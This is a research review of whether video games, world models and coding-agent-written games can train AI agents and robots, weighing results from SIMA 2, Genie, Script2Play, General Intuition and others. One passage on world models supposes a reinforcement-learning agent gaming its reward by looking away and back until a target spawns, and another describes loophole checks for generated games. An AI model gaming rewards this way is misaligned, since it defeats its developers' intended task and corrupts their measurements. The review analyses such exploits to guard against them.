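Such experiments are feasible, since *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar one with first-person video of people using their hands. All the models trained for the same number of updates, with 75% of the examples from people and 25% from robots. Only the amount of distinct human video varied, from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours, so models with less video saw the same clips more often.

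Using all of the video instead of 1% of it reduced the error in predicting a robot's wrist movements by 10% to 20%. Success at simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one kind of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. With 240 attempts per model, neither increase is convincing alone, but they are consistent with each other and with the smaller wrist errors. Variety also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues used a similar number of hours from only one dataset, wrist errors were about three to six times as large as with mixed sources.

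More human video did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist turns or the fingers move, even with hundreds of hours of footage of real hands. Recordings of key presses are therefore unlikely to teach a model more about finger movement.

### A game that records hands

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Gameplay to Policy*, built a virtual-reality cooking game called Project Kitchen. Players follow recipes with their bare hands instead of a keyboard, while a headset tracks 26 joints in each hand. They unlock new cuisines and follow a branching story, which should keep them playing for longer than they would repeat a demonstration in a laboratory.

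The training method, Game2Policy, extracts from every grasp where the player's palm was when the hand closed and how the hand then moved before letting go. It uses these as hints rather than copying the player's movements, because a robot's gripper is very different from a hand. The software also marks the point of contact in the pictures from the preceding second and a half, so a network can learn to predict from a picture of an untouched bowl where a hand will take hold of it. The robot's control program receives these predictions along with its camera picture.

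The researchers trained the network on ten hours of play. They then tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, fitted with a simple gripper. For each task, the robot had only ten demonstrations by a person controlling it remotely:

| Task | No game data | Same network without game training | With game training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pouring | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
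| Using a tool | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All | 30 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

The increase from 30 to 41 is about 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so game training probably helped, but we can't tell by how much. The middle column shows that adding the network without training it on the game didn't help. This is a better control than D2E's, but it doesn't show that a game is a better source of grasps than, for example, kitchen videos.

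In simulation, training on ten hours of game play raised the average success rate on three tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite from 64.8% to 74.7%, with five demonstrations of each task. Without the game, 50 demonstrations of each task achieved 76.5%, so the play helped almost as much as 45 more demonstrations per task. With 50 demonstrations, the benefit of the game fell to about four points.

Training on the commercial games used by Zhou and colleagues helped less with the same three tasks. Successes out of 50 rose from 40 to 49 for putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, but fell from 42 to 39 for putting cheese in a bowl and from 47 to 45 for putting a bowl on a plate. The comparison is unfair to them because their model started from a much higher level. We would still expect a difference in this direction, because Project Kitchen records how people grasp objects, while a commercial game usually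 replaces grasping with a key press.

Li, Zhu and colleagues designed their game to collect data, and it has little in common with Valheim or No Man's Sky. Their result supports using games to get people to demonstrate hand movements, but not the claim that commercial games already contain what a robot needs.

### General Intuition's bet

General Intuition, which trains AI on clips of commercial video games, has raised $220m at a $6.2bn valuation. Its data comes from Medal, a sister company whose software lets players record and share short clips. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has more than 17 million players a month, who are on course to upload three billion clips a year.

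According to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), General Intuition's clips come with a record of which button the player pressed and when. The company therefore doesn't have to work out the actions from the picture, unlike the D2E and NitroGen projects. Dina's *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (2026) reports that OpenAI bid $500 million for the data and the startup rejected the offer.

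General Intuition raised $134 million in October 2025 and $320 million in June 2026, the latter at a valuation of $2.3 billion. It raised another $220 million in September at a valuation of $6.2 billion, according to Takahashi (2026) in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*. These valuations reflect investors' expectations and don't show what a robot can do.

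The main public evidence about robots is a demonstration. Silicon Canals reports that a model trained entirely on games controlled a four-legged robot after fine-tuning on eight minutes of robot data. This is still game pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but it used so little robot data that it comes closer to direct control than the experiments with arms do. A walking robot is a favourable case, because the model may only have to steer it, as it would with a gamepad.

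The demonstration doesn't show how much the games contributed. To measure that, the company would have to take a similar model with no game training, fine-tune it on the same eight minutes, run both models over the same routes, and publish how often each succeeded. The Robot Report's article on the June funding describes the plan to build models for physical environments but contains no robot results.

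Several of the company's other statements are still unverified. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, says its models can act in real time in environments they were not trained on, and that the leading robot models train on less than 1% of the action data available to his company. The 1% figure is at least the right order of magnitude. If a clip lasts 30 seconds, three billion clips are 25 million hours, and the largest robot datasets contain around half a million hours, or 2% of that. Over several years of clips, the share could easily fall below 1%.

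But an hour of clips is less useful than an hour of robot data. Training on Liu and colleagues' small, well-chosen set of recordings gave better results than training on NitroGen's far larger one, even at playing games. Medal's clips are also moments that players chose to save, so they probably contain many more narrow escapes and spectacular kills than routine walks across a room.

De Witte presents this as an advantage. Takahashi quotes him as saying that the company sees more accidents in simulation each day than happen across the United States, and that more people are playing with steering wheels at any moment than Waymo has cars on the road. Driving is a good example because a player with a steering wheel makes nearly the same movements as a driver. Real crashes are also rare, and collecting data on them is dangerous. However, people crash in games partly because doing so has no real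 consequences, and a car that flips over in a racing game may not move like a real one. A model could learn from these clips what leads to a crash, but it would need another source to learn how people drive when they are afraid of crashing.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this, since the company has started to make its models available.

### Where else robot data comes from

The biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, as Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out. Robotics has no equivalent of the internet to draw on, so researchers are trying several ways to make up for it:

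| Source | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely | The robot's own movements, with real objects | Slow, and every operator needs a robot |
| Handheld grippers and similar devices | Real objects and movements that a robot can copy fairly directly | Each collector needs special hardware |
| First-person video | People doing a very wide range of real tasks | Software has to estimate the hand movements |
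| Robot simulators | Exact robot movements, no breakages | Simplified contact, and often repetitive behaviour |
| Commercial games | Enormous numbers of recordings, sometimes with exact key presses | The actions are not ones a robot performs |

Teleoperation is the standard for robot training data because it provides exactly what a robot model has to output. Even projects that use games rely on it for the last stage of training. Li, Zhu and colleagues needed ten teleoperated demonstrations per task, and Choi and colleagues collected 208 for one task with a cube.

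First-person video seems the most direct competitor to games. Like games, it is plentiful and needs no robot, but it shows real hands touching real things. Nobody recorded the movements themselves, so they have to be estimated from the video. In one large collection of kitchen videos, Li, Zhu and colleagues found that hand tracking dropped out about once every two seconds, roughly ten times as often as in their virtual-reality game. Yuan and colleagues kept only about a tenth of their 18,000 hours of raw video after filtering. Even so, a slightly wrong estimate of how someone lifted a mug is probably more useful to a robot arm than an error-free record of a key press in a game.

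Robot simulators are as safe as games, and they also let the model practise with the body it will control. But their demonstrations can be repetitive. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared demonstrations from two LIBERO suites with play in the game Project Kitchen. In half of the LIBERO task groups, the robot always approached an object in essentially the same way, which was not true of any group from the game.

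Developers of recent robot models mostly emphasise sources of training data other than games. The robotics company Generalist collects its data with devices it calls "data hands". It had over half a million hours of this data, according to *GeneralistAI*, a page by boldstart, one of its investors. Runway's *Praxis-1*, an openly available model, builds on the company's video pretraining to control real robots. Yuan and colleagues write that developers commonly start with a model pretrained on images and text, or one pretrained on video, and then train it on demonstrations by robots, people or both.

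These descriptions are too general to rule out games. A large video collection may well include some gameplay, and Pantograph, which wants to build robots, has chosen to develop its methods in Minecraft. But the developers' advertising emphasizes real objects and real hands.

They have a practical reason to prefer such data as long as nobody knows how many demonstrations an hour of commercial game play can replace. Li, Zhu and colleagues could estimate this for their ten hours of play because they varied the number of demonstrations. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues varied it, so a robotics company can't tell whether 200 hours of GTA V and Minecraft would save it an afternoon or a week of teleoperation.

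## Can generated worlds supply the variety instead?

Two newer methods could provide far more worlds than the seven licensed games SIMA 2 trained on. One uses a world model to produce each frame in response to the agent's actions. The other has a language model write games as ordinary code.

### A world made one frame at a time

An ordinary game stores the state of its world, s, and updates it according to fixed rules, F. A renderer, R, then draws the picture that the player sees, o:

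sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ) and oₜ = R(sₜ)

Here aₜ is the player's action. If the player locks a door and walks away, the door stays locked in the stored state until something unlocks it.

DeepMind's Genie 3 keeps no explicit record of this kind. It predicts the next frame from a description of the world, w, and from the frames and actions so far:

oₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | w, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

In a generated world, whether a locked door stays locked depends on what the network has learned about doors and on whether the frames that showed it being locked are recent enough for the network to use.

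To learn this from video, a network has to link changes on the screen to the actions that caused them, but most video doesn't record those actions. A Genie researcher says in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that the first Genie learned its own set of action codes from unlabelled video, much as some robotics projects do. DeepMind trained one such model on platform games and a separate one on robot data.

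*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns a text prompt into a world a user can explore at 24 frames a second. The world stays largely consistent for several minutes, and the model can draw on frames from up to about a minute earlier. While exploring, the user can also type a prompt to introduce an event, such as a change of weather or a new character.

Genie 3 can vary places, weather and creatures almost without limit. It is much weaker on menus, because legible text often appears only if the text prompt contains it. An agent can also do only a narrow range of things directly, since typed events come from outside the agent. Genie 3 would also seldom show on-screen prompts like those that helped SIMA 2 in The Gunk.

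### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

The SIMA Team used Genie 3 to generate photorealistic city scenes and natural landscapes, and asked SIMA 2 to go to particular places in them. The agent did so in a wide range of scenes without further training. The tasks were mainly navigation, which is what Genie 3 supports best. *SIMA 2* gives examples but no success rate for this test, so we don't know how reliable the agent is.

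The team then let SIMA 2 practise in Genie 3, using the self-improvement loop they had first run in ASKA. The agent practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100. It had not practised in natural scenes, but its scores also rose on most of the test tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

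The gain in natural scenes is the more interesting result because the agent can't have got it by memorising streets. But a Gemini model produced all the scores, both for training and for the final comparison, and the team report no independent sign of progress like the shelter the agent built in ASKA.

The training and test scenes also came from the same world model. SIMA 2 had never acted in Genie 3 before, so it may have partly learned how Genie 3 responds to the keyboard and mouse, which would help in any scene Genie 3 generates. Testing the improved agent in an unfamiliar commercial game would show how much of the gain was more general. The SIMA Team call the experiment preliminary.

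### Games written by a coding agent

Liu and colleagues' experiments with small Roblox games, published in November 2026, are the best test so far of the other method. Their pipeline, Script2Play, has five steps:

1. Researchers write a specification. It names a skill, the camera view, the controls, the task, and the permitted range for quantities such as speed and gravity.
2. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 writes the game, a generator for its scenes, and a program that checks whether the player has succeeded. It also writes a scripted teacher that plays the game.
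3. Automated tests reject games that are broken, too hard for the teacher, or too easy to pass without the intended skill.
4. The teacher plays the accepted games. It reads exact positions from the game's state but acts only through the keyboard and mouse. The pipeline keeps only successful attempts.
5. A model with four billion parameters learns to copy the teacher's actions. It receives the instruction and the current picture, but not the state.

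In one of the games, Laser Maintenance Bridge, the player has to wait for a sweeping laser, jump a gap and perhaps crouch under a second laser. The same scene comes with two instructions, one to stop at the first marker and one to go on to the second, so a model can't learn the task from the scenery alone. The teacher succeeded in 988 of 990 recorded attempts. The recordings total 1.6 hours, or about six seconds per attempt.

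The pipeline produced 123.4 hours of play in 41 Roblox games, and Liu and colleagues added 26.9 hours of scripted play in Minecraft, an existing game. The training used no human play, but the researchers wrote the specifications, supplied artwork, and spot-checked the code and a short video of each new game.

They then tested the model on a Minecraft benchmark alongside commercial models running at low reasoning effort. The table shows success rates in per cent:

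| Model | Acting in the world | Menus | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.7 | 96.0 | 71.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.7 | 84.9 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Script2Play | 63.9 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 68.9 |
| Game-TARS (its best version here) | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 64.5 |

This is a very good result for such a small model, but it doesn't show transfer to a new game, because the model had trained in Minecraft. Gemini 4 Argon did much better on average without any of this training.

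The tests in unfamiliar engines are more informative. Script2Play averaged 0.640 on five games built in Unreal Engine, while the best commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.473. The games paused during model inference, and the comparison left out newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon. Script2Play also did worse than GPT-5.5 at escaping from a locked scene, scoring 0.420 against 0.720.

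In ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, Script2Play averaged 12.92 points across four maps. Game-TARS, a much larger model trained on far more gameplay, scored 14.54, and GPT-5 scored 11.32. Script2Play scored 22.94 on a map where it had to hold a line against approaching enemies, but only 4.08 on one where it had to search for enemies, health and ammunition. It sees one frame at a time, so it can't remember which rooms it has already searched.

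The generated games seem to have helped this transfer more than the Minecraft recordings. A version trained only on the Minecraft recordings averaged 0.028 on the five Unreal games, although it also started from a different pretrained model.

Liu and colleagues also compared scripted play with human play by training two copies of a model on 8.7 hours of Minecraft each, one from the scripted teacher and one from people. On tasks that neither had trained on, the copy that learned from the script scored 10 to 18 percentage points higher, depending on the length of training. Even 40.4 hours of human play gave a lower average than the 8.7 hours of scripted play, though it was better for learning menus. This is good evidence for scripted teachers but not for generated worlds, since both copies learned in the same commercial game.

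### What each source of worlds is good for

| | Licensed commercial games | World models such as Genie | Games written by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | Lasts as long as the saved game | About one minute of visual memory in Genie 3 | Lasts as long as the program runs |
| Depth of rules | Long chains of crafting, building and trade | Mostly moving around, plus typed events | A few mechanics in each game so far |
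| Cost per hour | A licence, a GPU for each copy, and human players | A large network has to produce every frame | Probably low once the game works |
| Access to ground truth | Usually only the screen | Only the generated frames | Complete |
| Risk of exploitation | Bugs in the game, loopholes in the checks | Errors in the world and in the model that scores it | Loopholes in new and little-tested rules |

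Minecraft stays consistent for far longer than the worlds Genie generates. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft spent more than 27 hours in one world and needed things they had built or stored hours before. Genie 4, the latest version, allows about two minutes at a time, so the same run would take more than 800 separate sessions. Games written as code don't have this problem, because they store their state. But Liu and colleagues used them for tasks lasting seconds, so nobody has yet shown that a coding agent can write a world worth spending 27 hours in.

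Costs are harder to compare, because neither DeepMind nor Liu and colleagues give a figure per hour. At 24 frames a second, Genie 3 has to generate 86,400 frames an hour, and each may depend on information from the previous 1,440. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) argues that extending this memory to hours or days would take immense computing power. An ordinary game engine needs far less computation per frame. Using coding agents to build a game also costs money, but the finished game can produce new scenes and demonstrations for as long as researchers want.

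Using world models may also require permission. TechSpot points out that game companies such as Nintendo could challenge practical uses of Genie over copyright.

Exploitation is a particular danger in world models. Oasis, a 2024 model that imitates Minecraft, created a new world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground (Willison, 2024). Suppose an agent in such a world has to find a red mushroom. It could search the forest, or it could keep looking down at the ground and up again until a mushroom appeared. If each new scene had a 5% chance of containing one nearby, 20 glances would succeed 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning would reward this habit, which is useless in a world that doesn't change when the agent looks away.

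Genie 3's longer memory makes that trick harder, and the SIMA Team do not report that SIMA 2 found anything like it. But they had no stored state to check Gemini's scores against, so a subtler version could be hard to notice.

When games are written as code, researchers can look for loopholes before training. Liu and colleagues check that a player rarely succeeds by doing nothing, holding down the forward key or pressing random keys. They also run the teacher with the wrong goal, for example shooting the blue targets when the instruction says red, and discard the game if the checker accepts this too often. These precautions are sensible, but they only catch shortcuts that somebody thought of. Script2Play's student has little opportunity to find other shortcuts, because it copies successful play instead of searching for reward.

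### Genie 4 and other models in late 2026

Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). This public version stopped after 60 seconds and could respond slowly to the controls, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*. In February, Waymo built a driving simulator on Genie 3 that generates camera images and lidar readings, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)*. Waymo wanted to simulate situations that its cars hardly ever meet. This may be a better use of such a model than replacing games, since a dangerous moment on the road often lasts only a few seconds.

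*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of Genie on 27 October, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Subscribers got it on 18 November. The new time limit is roughly two minutes, twice the old one (gen-ai.news, *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences*, 2026).

Gemini models now help keep Genie 4's worlds coherent. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes one that monitors the incoming frames, plans what should happen and checks whether it did. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift. Viewers of its demonstrations spotted a castle tower that changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist who gained a helmet although the prompt said he had none. Popular AI also notes that Google's launch examples include no physics benchmark that others could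 reproduce. A watermelon that bursts convincingly in one clip could still behave wrongly when it falls from a different height.

### New rules or familiar ones?

Genie's worlds all come from one network, so even ten thousand of them share whatever it failed to learn. They are therefore not the independent draws that the statistical case for variety assumes. If the network never learned how objects move in low gravity, generating more worlds won't correct that.

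Oasis is an extreme example because its developers trained it on footage of a single game. Kowatek's *Google’s Genie 2 “world model” reveal leaves more questions than answers* describes how realistic starting pictures had to turn into Minecraft blocks before it gave good results. Genie learned from much broader video and can produce scenes that probably no video contains, but it is less clear that it can produce new rules. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) concludes that learned models can already replace hand-written graphics and physics where a world has clear visual regularities. That condition excludes much of what makes Satisfactory or Space Engineers difficult, such as a factory that stops because a part ran out somewhere off the screen.

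Researchers could test whether Genie supplies new dynamics as well as new scenery. They might ask it for a world in which doors open only for someone carrying a lamp, then try 100 doors with the lamp and 100 without. Genie would pass if the rule held nearly every time, including after the player had put the lamp down and come back for it. DeepMind's demonstrations so far don't include a test of this kind.

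A coding agent can write the lamp rule in a few lines, and the program will then apply it every time. Code is in principle the better source of new dynamics, but Liu and colleagues took the skills for their games from existing games and tests, so the results mostly recombine familiar mechanics. They also kept only games that the scripted teacher could win at least 95% of the time, which probably removes many problems that require exploration or long planning. All 41 games also share one engine and one library of code.

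Some researchers are trying to combine the two methods. *PlayGen2* (November 2026) presents a playable world model with an explicit 3D state, and it cites other projects from the same year that use a coding agent as the "world brain" or keep one shared state for several players. If such hybrids work, a program could keep the lamp and the doors in memory while a network draws them. A person or coding agent would still have to think of rules as rich as those a studio develops over several years.

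## Is training in games a route to general capability?

Games let a model practise acting in a 3D world. This practice might be necessary for general capability, or it might just be one of many things that help. The first claim is much bolder. *SIMA 2* leans towards it, describing the intelligence of models trained on text, images and video as "fundamentally disembodied and passive" and calling agents that act in 3D worlds the next great frontier.

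### Why acting might matter

The SIMA Team start from Moravec's paradox. They argue that models lack physical skill because training on text and images never required them to act or to understand the consequences of their actions.

Acting provides information that watching doesn't. Suppose a model watches thousands of videos of good players jumping over gaps. Good players jump only when they expect to make it, so nearly every jump succeeds, and the model may learn that any gap is safe to jump. An agent that tries both narrow and wide gaps soon learns that some are too wide to clear.

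But most of SIMA 2's training doesn't have this advantage. It consists of recordings of human play, which differ from ordinary video mainly by including the key presses and instructions. The agent learns what its own actions do only during reinforcement learning and when it practises by itself. The argument therefore supports reinforcement learning much more than behaviour cloning, although behaviour cloning is the easiest method to use with commercial games.

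A related argument is that a learner understands language better after connecting it with action. Someone who has walked behind a house to find its door knows something about "behind" that a dictionary doesn't convey. SIMA 2's recordings of one person giving instructions and another carrying them out connect words with actions. If the argument is right, training on these recordings should improve a model's understanding of language, at least about space and movement.

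The SIMA agents provide better evidence that language learned by reading helps an agent act than that acting in games builds general capability. SIMA 2, which started with the language Gemini had learned from text and images, follows instructions much better than SIMA 1. It can even work out that emojis of an axe and a tree mean it should chop down a tree. The team tested the trained model on coding, mathematics and science, but those tests don't show whether acting in games taught it more about words like "behind".

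### Gemini without game training

*SIMA 2* concludes that competence at acting does not emerge from pretraining on language and images, so developers have to train it explicitly. Its main evidence is a test of two Gemini models that had no training on SIMA's gameplay data. Flash-Lite, the model from which the team built SIMA 2, succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks across the ten training environments, and the larger Pro model succeeded on 7.0%. The scores were this low even though the team had put considerable effort into writing prompts that would get both models to output actions in the right format.

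This is convincing for those two models. Some of the failures may have been due to speed, since the shortest time limits were three seconds and Pro is a slower model. But in ByteDance Seed's tests for Lumine, general models did badly in Genshin Impact even when the game paused for them, so speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It's less clear what the models were missing, because a success rate of 7.0% could reflect either ignorance of the controls or a deeper gap in their understanding of space or of cause and effect. Flash-Lite might recognise that the berries are on the left and still fail because it doesn't know how far a mouse movement turns the camera. A fairly small amount of training could fix that. The case for games as a route to general capability depends on the models having the deeper gap.

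### Expertise without game worlds

The simplest objection is that general models now work at expert level in mathematics and programming, and none is known to have got there by training in game worlds. Some may have trained more in games than outsiders realise, since developers don't publish everything they train on. Still, their success is strong evidence that a model can learn advanced reasoning without a 3D world. It is much weaker evidence about physical skill, because being good at mathematics doesn't imply being good at physical tasks such as clearing a table.

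In SIMA 2, most of the general knowledge also came from Gemini. The SIMA Team attribute its success in Minecraft partly to what Gemini already knew about the world. When they use Gemini Pro to give SIMA 2 its instructions, they can replace Pro with a better model as soon as one comes out. This is practical, but Pro does the most general reasoning in the system and lacks the game training.

The team also measured what game training did to Flash-Lite's other abilities. The changes are relative to the score of the same model without SIMA's training:

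| Test | After fine-tuning on gameplay and other data | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team call these losses "modest" and "minor", and say that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. That is true of the average loss, which went from 15.3% to 14.4%, but the loss in coding doubled and the loss in science also grew.

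"Modest" seems to understate the loss on GPQA Diamond, the science test. If the original model answered 60% of the questions correctly, a relative loss of 19.5% would bring its score down to 48.3%. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model's lead over guessing would shrink by a third, from 35 points to about 23.

With 198 questions, the margin of error on such a difference is just under ten points, so the loss of nearly 12 is probably real. The mathematics result is less certain because the AIME competition has only 30 questions a year. If the team used one year's questions and the original model again scored 60%, the final loss would be fewer than three questions.

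The team reasonably compare SIMA 2 with models trained only on actions, which other researchers found can lose the ability to hold a conversation. SIMA 2 can still converse and reason, and for someone who wants a companion in a game, some loss of skill in chemistry is acceptable.

All three scores went down. If playing games taught reasoning that carried over to other subjects, we would hope to see at least one of them rise. But fine-tuning on almost any narrow material tends to lower scores in other areas, and Flash-Lite is a small model. A larger model, or one trained on games from the beginning, might lose nothing. The results show only that adding games at the end of training did not improve this model's general reasoning.

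### How newer models do

In April 2026, Ouyang and colleagues published GameWorld, a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. They tested 13 models in 18 combinations of model and controls. A model either used the keyboard and mouse directly or chose commands such as "move forward", which a program converted into key presses, and they tested some models both ways. The model had up to 100 actions per task, and a program judged success from the state of the game.

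The 18 combinations succeeded on between 12.4% and 21.2% of the tasks. A student who had never seen the games succeeded on 55.3%, and one who had studied the rules and practised the controls succeeded on 77.1%. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap is large. The games paused for the models, so slow thinking doesn't explain it. Trouble with the controls doesn't explain much of it either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 19.4% with the keyboard and mouse and 20.6% with commands.

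This supports the SIMA Team's view that general training left something out, and suggests that the models lacked more than knowledge of the keys. The models made the most progress in games of strategy and quick reactions, and were weakest at simple timing, such as dropping a block at the right moment, and at open-ended games. In the four simulation games, which include a copy of Minecraft, no combination succeeded on more than 15% of tasks, while the newcomer succeeded on 60%.

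GameWorld doesn't show that game training would have closed the gap. One model it tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, tied for the lowest success rate even though it belongs to a family that trained on roughly 2,600 hours of gameplay, according to an estimate by Liu and colleagues. But it is also one of the smallest models in the test, a disadvantage unrelated to games.

By November 2026, at least one general model had caught up in Minecraft. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 4 Argon outperformed their game-trained agent, Script2Play. They list no gameplay training for Gemini, although Google may have included some. The tasks differed from those on which the earlier Gemini models scored 3.2% and 7.0%, and the internet has a lot of material about Minecraft. Even so, those two scores are no longer a good guide to what a general model can do in a game.

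Game training still made a large difference on the five unfamiliar games in Unreal Engine. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model with 397 billion parameters, averaged 0.106 out of 1. Script2Play started from a four-billion-parameter model in the same family and averaged 0.640 after 150 hours of scripted play. It's hard to see what besides the training could explain this difference. So practice in games is an efficient way to teach a small model to play, though the Minecraft result suggests that a strong enough general model may acquire much of the same ability in other ways.

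### One agent in four competitions

A computer-use agent is a model that operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, argue that such agents already have many of the skills that embodied tasks require. They entered one agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in four competitions at ECCV, a computer vision conference. They kept the agent the same and wrote a different program for it to operate in each:

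| Competition | Task | Place | Score | Best other score | Help from the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scan to use, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 | Other models outlined the part |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 | Another model outlined the objects and followed them |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | Not given | Numbered exits; another model acted as the guide |
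| VLNVerse | Reach a place described in words | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 | Buttons moved and turned the camera |

This is a very good result for an agent that nobody tuned for any of these competitions. But the software did much of the work. For example, when the agent clicked on a drawer handle, specialised models identified which points of the scan belonged to the handle. The video task didn't involve moving through a world. In the navigation tasks, the agent moved a viewpoint rather than a body, and the scene paused until its next command.

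The competitions therefore tested whether the agent could find places and recognise what to act on. Commercial games also train these skills, and they are the part of the training most likely to be useful to a robot. If a general model is already good at them, training in games adds less.

Aggarwal and Welleck think that skills learned on software, such as precise clicking and exploration, carry over to these tasks, but their comparison gives some reason to doubt that clicking matters much. They had the same model do a sample of the tasks through text commands instead of a screen. Its scores with the screen were 1.3 and 1.4 points higher in two competitions, and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower in the others. If skill with a mouse were essential, the model should have scored consistently lower without one. General visual understanding seems a better explanation than precise clicking.

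Another experiment tested motor control by training two models on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks with a simulated pair of robot arms. One was π0.5, a vision-language-action model made for robots. The other was Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary model of images and text, which wrote its movements as plain text. Qwen succeeded in 56% of 1,000 new attempts and π0.5 in 59%, a difference within the margin of error of about four points.

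So a general model can learn some motor control without a special design or robot pretraining, but this one needed demonstrations on the robot arms. It also took about 400 milliseconds to produce an action and received a new picture only once a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping mug. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that a humanoid, with many more motors, would need a more compact way of writing actions.

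Their paper supports training in virtual worlds. They expect a single model to eventually write code, operate computers and control robots, and they want to train it by reinforcement learning in large numbers of simulated environments. But they ask for realistic physics and programs that can check success, which research environments provide much more readily than Valheim does.

### Are screen skills and embodied skills the same ability?

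If operating software and acting in a 3D world were one ability, training on both should help with both. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniActor*, tested this with phone and computer interfaces on one side and a simulated robot arm on the other. They trained versions of Qwen2-VL, a general model with seven billion parameters, and measured success rates in per cent:

| Training | Robot arm | Phone, one described step | Phone, only the goal given | Tasks across several apps |
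|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces only | – | 89.4 | 73.8 | 63.0 |
| Robot arm only | 63.4 | – | – | – |
| Both, in one network | 50.5 | 85.3 | 64.7 | 60.8 |
| Both, in almost completely separate networks | 59.5 | 86.3 | 75.4 | 63.9 |
| Both, sharing only the early layers | 69.5 | 86.4 | 77.5 | 66.0 |

Simply mixing the data made the model worse at everything. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared how each kind of training changed the network. If d₁ is the list of changes to a group of the network's parameters after training on interfaces, and d₂ is the list after training on the robot arm, their similarity is

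s = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

A similarity of 1 means both kinds of training push the parameters in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. The similarity was much higher in the early layers, which are closer to the picture and the instruction, than in the later layers, which are closer to the action. The researchers therefore shared the first eight layers between both tasks and gave each task its own copy of the rest.

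The resulting model beat the one trained only on the robot arm by 6.1 points, and the one trained only on interfaces by 1.2 points on average. This suggests that the two abilities overlap in understanding what is on the screen and what the user wants, but differ in how they produce actions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the almost completely separate networks scored 3.9 points lower than the model trained only on the robot arm, when they should have matched it. Differences of a few points may therefore come from details of the training.

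The conflict may also be milder for games. Yang and colleagues' robot arm needs seven numbers for each movement (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper), while the interface tasks need actions such as a tap at a certain point. Commercial games and office programs both use a keyboard and mouse, so practice in games might combine more easily with computer use than with robot control. Consistent with this, ByteDance Seed's Game-TARS improved at Minecraft when its training also included computer work and general data.

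### Does playing games improve reasoning elsewhere?

The most direct test is *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two simple games and then gave it mathematics questions with diagrams. In Snake, which had two snakes on a ten-by-ten board, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned another 0.1.

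The model improved on mathematics tests and on questions from many other subjects, although its game training contained no equations or worked solutions. Its average gain on three mathematics tests was larger than that of a model other researchers had trained on mathematics problems. The game Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and the game Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. Training on both games worked better than training on either one alone.

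This is good evidence that something learned from a game can carry over to a very different task. But the model may not have learned it from playing. The prompts described the board in words, with coordinates, and included hints about how to reason, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Xie and colleagues report that prompt design was critical. A model that practises calculating with coordinates could well get better at coordinate geometry even without playing a game.

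Transfer to other games was also uneven. Across seven Atari games, the trained model's total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 points of that 998-point gain came from Ms. Pacman. In Breakout, its score fell from 9 to 0.

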